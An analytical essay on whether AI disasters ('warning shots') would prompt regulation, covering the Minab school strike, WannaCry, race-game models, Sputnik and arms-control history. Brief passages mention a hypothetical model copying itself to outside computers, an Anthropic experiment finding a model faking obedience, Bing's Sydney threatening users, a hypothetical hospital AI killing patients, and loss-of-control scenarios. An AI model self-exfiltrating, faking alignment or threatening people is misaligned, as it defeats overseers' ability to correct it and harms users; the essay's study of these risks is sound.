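Campaigners often have a pandemic in mind when they talk about warning shots, but a pandemic would be very hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 flu began. Even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, it might carry no sign that its maker had used AI. The best evidence would probably be in the records of the company whose model was used. But companies may keep only the conversations that their safeguards flag as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop someone from designing a pathogen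 may also have failed to flag the conversation. A careful attacker could split the work among several accounts, or use a downloaded model that no company monitors. A company that did find the conversation would have a strong motive to keep quiet about it.

AI's part in a cyberattack would be easier to detect because, for example, an AI agent changes code faster than a person could. Public concern would depend mostly on how much the attack disrupted daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They didn't touch the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the panic buying that followed got the White House involved.

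Backlash is the weakest point in all four cases. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predicts similar arguments after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease. AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better system for stopping pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they could say that the model was not smart enough to notice and that the solution is a smarter one.

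The supplement also gives a reason to expect this problem in almost any AI disaster that people survive. It assumes that a system far more capable than humans would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could reasonably doubt that it showed anything about stronger ones. Someone who rejects this assumption can expect more informative failures on the way to far more capable systems.

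An event can lead to binding rules without meeting all seven criteria. The ozone hole was hardly visceral, and thalidomide's harm in Europe built up over years, yet both helped bring about such rules. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee good rules either. Chernobyl met nearly all of them, but the backlash left democracies with fewer and older reactors.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, which was running the AI model Claude. This software, made by Palantir, combines intelligence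 and lets officers plan strikes quickly.

The United States almost certainly fired the missile. By March 11 a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found it at fault, probably because of outdated data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays how the data came to be wrong. The military had classified the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Officials reviewed the building several times but did not correct the record.

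AI's share of the blame is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role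 Claude had played, if any.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI could have made the mistake more likely even if the error began with people and a person approved the strike. An old record can mislead a person as easily as a machine. Investigators blamed human error when the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. But as critics pointed out at a Washington hearing in September, an officer who has to approve targets very quickly has little time to discover that a record is out of date (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

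The full inquiry might show how much the speed mattered, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26. Investigators submitted them to the military command in April, and an official told KEYT that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Soon after the war began, however, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not know whether a person always approved strikes. "My plate is full already," he said in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. "I'm not looking for detail like that."

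American law holds commanders responsible for the targets they choose but sets no explicit limit on using AI to choose them, ABC 17 News reported. Congress considered changing this in its annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of June 10, which would require people to be able to supervise and stop such systems. The military would have to record how the systems select targets and track failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. A House committee voted to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

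It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Minab. The directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in 2023 members of Congress had proposed another part of the Senate text, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The clearest response to the strike is a House provision, listed by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, that would require the Pentagon to report on its Minab investigation. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. Congress had therefore passed none of these rules more than seven months after the strike.

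The records of target selection would be a fairly good response to the failure, since they would help investigators find out what Maven had recommended, but they would not fix an old database. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to add more AI, such as a program that compares each target with a public map and flags anything odd for a person to check. The Pentagon also moved towards more AI, announcing a new initiative on AI agents.

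The map check is sensible and might have saved the school. Such a fix makes a backlash against AI less likely, because the obvious remedy for a narrow failure is often a better system. People who fear losing control of AI want others to draw a different lesson from the disaster, but little in the accounts of Minab supports it. Former officials told O'Connor that the military's AI systems had largely done what their designers programmed them to do.

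### WannaCry and its many causes

Even when the causes of a disaster are clear, there may be several, and people then tend to fix the easiest one. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and kept it secret to use it for spying, until hackers obtained and published the agency's attack tool. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack. People could therefore justifiably place some of the blame on the agency, Microsoft, the organisations that had not installed the fix, or North Korea.

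Governments could deal with some of these causes at home. England's health service spent more on security and moved to a newer version of Windows. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding when to tell companies about software flaws federal agencies find. But within seven weeks of WannaCry, another attack, NotPetya, had already spread through the same flaw because many computers still lacked the fix.

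International rules changed little after WannaCry. A United Nations group of experts on how governments should behave in cyberspace ended its talks without agreement in June 2017, a month after the attack. The General Assembly adopted a treaty on cybercrime in 2024, but it mainly helps countries investigate and prosecute criminals and does not stop a state from hoarding software flaws.

If attackers used AI to do something similar, AI would be one more cause on a long list. Installing updates would still be cheaper and less controversial than restricting AI models. If a foreign government were responsible, anger at that government could easily crowd out interest in the tools it used.

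### Elmore's and Gwern's objections

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks confusion of this kind is the normal result of a disaster. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation.

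Elmore argues that an event serves as a warning only to people who already know what it would mean. They must have accepted in advance that such evidence is a sign of danger, recognise it quickly when it appears, and see something they can do in response. Her own example is ChatGPT. Her background in the study of language had convinced her that a computer able to hold a conversation would mean human-level AI was much closer than she had thought. When she saw ChatGPT do it, she left her job and, months later, founded the campaign group.

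Campaigners can teach people how to interpret an event without persuading them that it will probably happen, so an event people have been prepared for can still meet the criterion of being unexpected. Elmore, for example, knew what a talking computer would mean but did not expect to see one so soon.

A reader replied to Elmore by quoting a more basic objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". On this view, people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are only promising to be convinced when something convinces them. A failed attempt by a weak AI system tends to look silly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users. Microsoft treated this as a bug to patch, and Sydney became a joke. Each incident that passes without serious harm also makes the next one seem more normal.

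Two people can agree on the facts of an incident and still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose both think there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and then a company catches a model trying to copy itself onto outside computers. The first thinks this had a 50 per cent chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 5 per cent chance if it is not, so by Bayes' rule their estimate should rise to about 53 per cent. The second thinks any model trained on science fiction would do the same, whether or not AI is dangerous, so their estimate should stay at 10 per cent. People who choose these probabilities only after the incident can choose ones that support what they already believed.

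A near miss in October 2026 could be blamed on AI or on ordinary software flaws. On October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after checking the code with AI models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

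A worried observer could conclude that AI had exposed much of the web to attack and that the world had been lucky, while another could conclude that defenders had used AI to find the flaws first, making the web safer. The second reading probably has more appeal, because the researchers did use AI and the disaster was only a possibility.

### Whether the blame has to be accurate

Blame does not have to be correct to change policy, as the link between mad cow disease and Europe's freeze on genetically modified crops suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of Iraq. The United States overthrew Iraq's government after the September 11 attacks, although that government had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to remove it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban much more capable AI could use a minor accident in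 the same way.

This reply is right about how politics can work, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The officials who wanted the war were already in government in 2001, and supporters of a ban on advanced AI would need to be in a similar position. Opponents of a ban can also wrongly blame a disaster on a foreign rival or on too little investment in AI. A law passed for the wrong reason may fit the real danger badly, just as the rule requiring proof that drugs work was a poor fit for the danger thalidomide posed.

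A concrete failure also makes it easier for campaigners to argue for regulation. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments are reluctant to regulate a technical risk that nobody has yet seen cause harm. After an incident, campaigners can ask governments to respond to something that has already gone wrong. This helps even if experts still disagree about the exact cause, as long as the public accepts that AI was involved.

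Different events could convince different groups. In a discussion on the site LessWrong, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor suggests giving politicians, military officers, the rich and the public separate demonstrations of what AI can do. Something like this happened by accident in 2026, when intelligence officials worried about Mythos and voters heard more about chatbots. But each group may ask for protection only from the danger it has seen. A forum essay, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not agree an event was a warning.

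The same LessWrong contributor proposes asking people before a demonstration to agree that something would have to be done if it succeeded. This would partly answer Gwern, because people would have to say in advance what would change their minds. But Elmore's account of a similar case is discouraging. She recalls that people in AI safety used to agree that a model caught faking its obedience would be a reason to stop development. When an experiment at Anthropic found a model doing so, experts argued over whether this was the behaviour they had meant, and the researchers told journalists that some coverage was misleading. The researchers may well have been right to correct it. A written agreement specifying both the test and the response would be harder to argue away, but officials would have to be fairly worried already to sign one.

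## Whether a disaster would come early enough and slow the race

Even a disaster that people rightly blame on AI has to come early enough for governments to act on it. Companies and countries racing one another would also have to slow down in response, even though each may fear that the others will not.

### The odds of a warning in time

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on timing. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose AI causes two kinds of disaster at random. Recoverable ones, which leave people able to respond, arrive at an average rate of *m* a year. Irrecoverable ones, such as a permanent loss of control, arrive at a rate of *x* a year. After the first recoverable disaster, governments need *L* years to get rules working in practice. The chance of a warning with enough time to act on it is then:

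*m* / (*m* + *x*) × e^(−*xL*)

The first part is the chance that a recoverable disaster comes first, and the second is the chance that no irrecoverable disaster follows during the response lag. The constant e is about 2.718.

If a recoverable disaster happens every two years on average (*m* = 0.5), an irrecoverable one every twenty years (*x* = 0.05), and the response lags by three years, the chance that a recoverable disaster comes first and the response takes effect in time is 0.91 × 0.86, or about 78 per cent. If irrecoverable disasters happen every four years on average (*x* = 0.25), the chance falls to about 31 per cent. Some past responses would have been too slow in the second case.

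| Response lag | Chance if *x* = 0.05 | Chance if *x* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months (cockpit doors after September 11) | 84% | 45% |
| 3 years | 78% | 31% |
| 7 years (an early end to CFCs after the ozone hole) | 64% | 12% |
| 10 years (the reactor safety treaty after Chernobyl) | 55% | 5% |

More frequent warnings would help only up to a limit. Even if recoverable disasters happened every week, the chance could not rise above e^(−*xL*), which is 47 per cent when the risk *x* is 0.25 and the lag *L* is three years. Only a shorter lag or a lower risk would raise that limit.

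All these figures are chances of having time, and the rules must also work. If they have an even chance of working, 78 per cent becomes 39 and 31 becomes 16. The formula also assumes that the first recoverable disaster sets off reform, but many disasters do not. If only one in five does, the useful value of *m* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the chances of having time fall from 78 and 31 per cent to 57 and 13 per cent.

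Constant rates are unrealistic for a technology that is improving fast. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) more plausibly assume that the danger grows as the most capable AI gets further ahead of safety research and of society's preparations. Suppose *x* is 0.05 today but doubles every year. If a recoverable disaster happened now, the world would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through the next three years. If it happened two years from now, the chance for the following three years would be about 13 per cent. An early disaster therefore leaves much more time, but it would come from a weaker system, so people could more easily dismiss it.

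The two rates are also unlikely to be independent, because the same weaknesses can cause both kinds of disaster. A small accident might lead companies to fix a fault that would have caused a large one, or it might be a sign that the large one is closer than expected. Some risk would also remain after the rules took effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already too capable stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

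The lag can also start late, because officials cannot respond to an incident until they hear about it. Like the state laws that might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the EU's AI Act mostly requires actual harm before a company must report an incident, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). But a company may see that someone has taken its model, or used it for help with a biological weapon, and be unable to see whether harm follows. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox at once, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

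If AI systems take over AI research and speed it up sharply, governments may have to act faster than they ever have. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that governments would have much less time to adapt, and recommends that they keep emergency plans for extreme progress, including plans for a loss of control.

### What political will could not restore

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks how a government could survive a disaster and have years to respond, but no longer have the means to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares used to head.

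Barnett starts from a plan for stopping frontier AI in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and a few factories make nearly all of them, so states could gather the chips in monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory. Rival states would check one another's compliance. The plan works much less well once a dangerous model exists, because a handful of chips is enough to run the model.

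Barnett then lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Examples | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Smuggled or hidden chips, factories in more countries | 0 of 3 |
| Training limits | Training spread over many small sites, more efficient methods | 2 of 4 |
| Dangerous models | A company trains one, releases it, or lets it run on its own | 3 of 3 |
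| Politics | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, states that refuse inspections | 0 of 5 |

A disaster could greatly reduce the problems in the last group. It might weaken the companies' influence or make a government accept inspectors it had always refused, and Barnett rates both problems as reversible. But the five developments rated almost impossible to reverse are all technical, and public anger can't undo them.

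More efficient training methods are one example. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slowest rate, which is still a large data centre, and less than one at the fastest. Few people would expect the fastest rate to last three years, but the plan would fail well before the number of chips needed fell to one.

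Existing copies of models are another difficulty. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a hand-sized drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that a company has deleted them all. If a company had published a dangerous model's weights before the disaster, the model would already have spread too far to control, as encryption had by 2001.

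People also might not notice when control became impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a company trains a model, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they have clear evidence. An earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), called for states to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before they had decided to use it.

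The institute favors a halt, and Barnett judges everything by whether governments could still enforce one with great confidence. He accepts that scattered chips would matter less to governments that wanted only liability rules or company reports. The paper also gives no dates. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so the window might well still be open if a disaster happened next year. Barnett makes a good case that the window can close without anyone noticing, but he does not show that it will close before a disaster.

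### Why Tan expects a warning shot to fail

A disaster that comes in time may still not slow anyone down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches this conclusion from a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. David Tan, a finance scholar, assumes that the first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize *V* while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

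Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *pV* − *I*. The catastrophe term cancels because a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. The leader can expect −460 and the follower −500, so leading is better by 40. Then suppose that after a smaller disaster, both sides believe a catastrophe would cost them 10,000 each. The leader can now expect −4,960 and the follower −5,000. Both sides are much more afraid, but neither has any more reason to stop, because leading is still better by 40.

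Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a player rushes to deploy despite expecting to end up worse off. In this example, the region runs from 20 to 1,020 before the warning and from 20 to 10,020 after it. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country can expect to survive if neither it nor its rival attacks. As long as the rival holds back, the harm from war counts only against attacking, so it does not cancel out when the country compares its two options, and a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back.

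A warning could speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a company gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, leading is better by 140 than letting the rival lead. If a warning raises that loss to 10,000, the advantage grows to 1,040, because the company now sees itself as saving the world from a careless rival. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work in much this way.

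Some leaders seem to believe that the winner of the AI race takes everything. Donald Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to the commentary *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

But Tan's conclusion allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, either by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system or by sharing the prize. People who hope for a disaster usually expect it to produce laws. Tan's model is a good argument against the view that fear alone will slow the race, but a much weaker one against the view that a disaster would slow it through legislation. This exception applies better to a race within one country than to one between the United States and China, since no authority can impose a law on both.

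### When the shared cost stops cancelling

The cancellation also depends on which choices Tan compares. Tan compares leading with following on the same day, when the chance of catastrophe is the same for both. But a company can also compare deploying today with deploying next year, and in the model, more time for safety research makes a system safer.

Suppose a year of research would raise the chance of a safe system from 50 to 60 per cent, and that if both rivals wait, each has an even chance of deploying first. With the earlier numbers, waiting is then worth −375 to each, compared with −460 for deploying today. Waiting is the better choice whenever a catastrophe would cost more than 150, so a warning shot that raised both rivals' estimate of that cost from 100 to 1,000 would change their decision from deploying to waiting. But a company that waits while its rival deploys today gets −500.

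Tan's conclusion is also weaker if the loser gets a share of the prize. The harm from a catastrophe still cancels out when a player compares leading with following, but the player has less reason to rush to lead. In the example, that reason disappears if the follower receives 40 per cent of the prize. Each side can then consider whether deploying is worth the risk at all, and the harm from a catastrophe counts in full in that decision. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits of AGI, although a country that had just won such a race might not keep its promise.

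Liability removes the cancellation, because only the leader pays it. Tan calculates that a penalty of twice *D* would make a company as careful as society would want, but admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin. A much smaller penalty would still change the decision in the example. If the leader stood to lose a deposit of more than 80 when its system proved unsafe, leading would no longer be better than following. The deposit has to be large compared with the prize but need not match the cost of the catastrophe, so a regulator might be able to require it. A company would have to pay it in advance, since nobody could collect it after the worst outcome.

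Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach a more hopeful result with a similar shared cost. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost *c*. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance. A country can then expect these payoffs:

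| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country does better by 16 if it accelerates too, whatever *c* is, which is Tan's cancellation. But if the rival is cautious, the country does better by accelerating only when *c* is below 16. A disaster that raised both countries' estimate of *c* from 10 to 30 would not end the race by itself, but it would make an agreement to stop racing stable for the first time, because each country would now expect to lose by breaking it.

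Tan replies that this describes countries before a race begins, whereas the real race is already under way and each side expects the other to keep accelerating. The disagreement is mainly about whether a rival could be persuaded to stop. Abraham and colleagues say that countries would need ways to verify each other's restraint, and that each would need to understand the risk and know that the other does too. A public disaster would do much to create that shared understanding, since each government would see it and know that the other had seen it, but it would not help with verification. Abraham and colleagues add that accidents might also slow the race by causing a public backlash, which could stall the country that was moving fastest and shrink the advantage of accelerating.

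In other models, enough fear could make restraint worthwhile even without trust. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a country that pauses and still wins will build AI safely. Joining a rival's race therefore adds to the risk, because it makes certain that the winner will be a country that raced. In one version of their model, with evenly matched countries and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about nine times, a country should pause even if its rival races. They think the conditions for a pause are still limited today. A country that is behind may also keep racing after the leader has paused, because it has less to lose.

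*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, offers a simpler rule. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make a mutual pause stable. One reader replied that some leaders might value winning far more than this because they hope superintelligent AI would save them from ageing and death.

Fudenberg and Koh come closest to reversing Tan's result. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a disaster would end the profits of both. When the risk is low, they race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. The leader can reduce the danger alone because the danger depends on the most capable AI in the world, which is its own. News that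 AI was more dangerous than people had thought could therefore slow these firms down.

Two of their findings make timing important again. If AI has already moved far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much during the long wait for safety to catch up. Unless the risk is high, firms also find it harder to hold back when they can hide their best models for a long time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

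These models cannot show what real governments would do, because they treat each country as a single decision-maker that weighs consequences correctly, and their results depend on assumptions that nobody can measure. But together they suggest that Tan's strongest claim, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the race, holds only when a rival is certain to go ahead and restraint cannot make the outcome any safer.

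### Sputnik

In the models, a warning usually shows both sides how dangerous the technology is, but a shock can also show one side that it is losing. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile that August, but neither had alarmed them as much. They wondered, with a satellite passing overhead, what would stop the Soviets from launching a larger one with nuclear warheads.

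Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into schools and universities. The National Science Foundation had received only $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what one of its main advocates had proposed. By 1959 its budget was three times its pre-Sputnik level. As with the oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez*, supporters already had their proposals and needed only a reason for Congress to fund them.

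Sputnik met most of the criteria for an effective warning shot. It was sudden, everyone could picture it, and nobody doubted who had launched it. But Americans concluded that they needed better rockets, and politicians spent the next few years warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By late 1961, photographs from American satellites had shown that the United States was actually ahead, but the fear had already sped up the arms race.

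The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the American and Soviet governments both fear a nuclear war that neither wanted. Within a year they had agreed on a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but they kept building missiles.

An AI disaster could resemble either event. If a Chinese model crippled an American power grid, many officials would conclude that the United States had fallen behind and must catch up. That reaction could itself be dangerous, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests. Participants in the experiment chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end. If each country had lost control of its own systems, the two governments would have more reason to see a common danger. But a model that escaped and did great damage would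 also show both governments how powerful a weapon it would be if they could control it.

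## Whether a technology can be governed without a disaster first

An AI disaster might come too late to help, or it might make rivals race harder. So it matters how likely governments are to control AI if no disaster happens.

Some people think governments can control AI without a shock, while others think they can do it only after one. A third group thinks governments can do it either way but would act sooner after a shock, and so would be more likely to act in time.

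Some invented numbers show how these positions differ. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of an AI shock that people survive. Governments have a 40 per cent chance of bringing AI under control in time after a shock, and a 10 per cent chance without one. Their overall chance is then:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28

Of those 28 percentage points, 24 come from futures that include a shock, but governments would have succeeded in some of those futures anyway. If shocks made no difference, the chance of success would be 10 per cent with or without one, so shocks add 18 points, or nearly two-thirds of the total.

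| Position | Success after a shock | Success without one | Overall | Points the shock adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible without a shock | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Only after a shock | 40% | 0% | 24% | 24 |
| Sooner with a shock | 40% | 10% | 28% | 18 |

Someone who holds the third position can truthfully say that a disaster isn't necessary, yet most of their optimism still depends on one.

David Krueger (2026), a machine-learning researcher who now works at the campaign group Evitable, holds the first position. He wrote in *Fortune* in March that the warning signs "are no longer subtle". Wilkinson and colleagues come close to the second, at least for fast progress on global rules. The forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot* fits the third. It argues that AI now looks more likely to misbehave in a public but survivable way than early writers on AI safety assumed, and that almost nobody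 is working out how to use such an event.

The dispute is mostly about the chance of success without a shock (the third column of the table). Optimists point to technologies that states have already restrained, but a shock came first in some of those cases.

### Nuclear weapons

A few people saw the need to control nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists a proposal by the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944 and another that September by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and Conant expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. They thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attacks could make anyone safe after that. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's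 idea in September 1944.

Governments took up international control of atomic energy only after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. An American plan of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes as a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. The Authority would have relied more on running plants itself than on inspecting plants run by others. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

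Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons as plainly as any shock could, and proposals for international control already existed, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other enough to agree on it. Domestic control was much easier because the US government had built the nuclear industry and already owned it. Congress put nuclear materials under a government monopoly within a year of Hiroshima.

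Later shocks led to narrower agreements, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline and the partial test ban of 1963. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, after years of public fear about fallout, so the Cuban missile crisis helped finish negotiations that were already under way. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted more tests after it than before.

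In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The explosion harmed nobody, but it showed exporters that their customers could turn civilian supplies into a nuclear explosive. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common export guidelines in 1978. The guidelines covered the kind of trade that had helped India. But they are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group, by then called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exempted India from one of the guidelines' main conditions.

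### Rules made before anyone was hurt

The ban on blinding laser weapons is the clearest example of states acting early. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law review article, says it was the first time in more than a century that states had banned the use of a specific weapon before it was widely deployed.

The ban on blinding laser weapons took a long time. Sweden first proposed one in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Louise Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Committee then held four meetings of experts to establish whether the weapons were coming and what they would do to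 people. One meeting studied battlefield injuries in detail, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him.

The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from public anger over landmines, which led governments to call a conference in Vienna for September 1995. Sweden had to press hard to get anything else discussed there. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a laser ban outright. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. The Pentagon reversed its position on September 1, and the conference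 adopted the ban on October 13.

According to Inter Press Service, reports that anyone had used such lasers in war were unsubstantiated. It quoted the president of the Red Cross committee as saying that states should ban them "before the disaster begins". But campaigners had relied on a conference that landmine victims had made possible. Doswald-Beck also thinks the news that the weapons were about to go on sale, a shock but not a disaster, ended much of the indifference among governments.

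Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the weapons had limited military use. The ban does not cover production, or accidental blinding by the lasers that armies use to aim weapons and measure distances. The Pentagon called those lasers "absolutely vital". Human Rights Watch cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical lasers without fully fielding any. The largest cloud companies are expected to invest more than a thousand times that amount in 2026.

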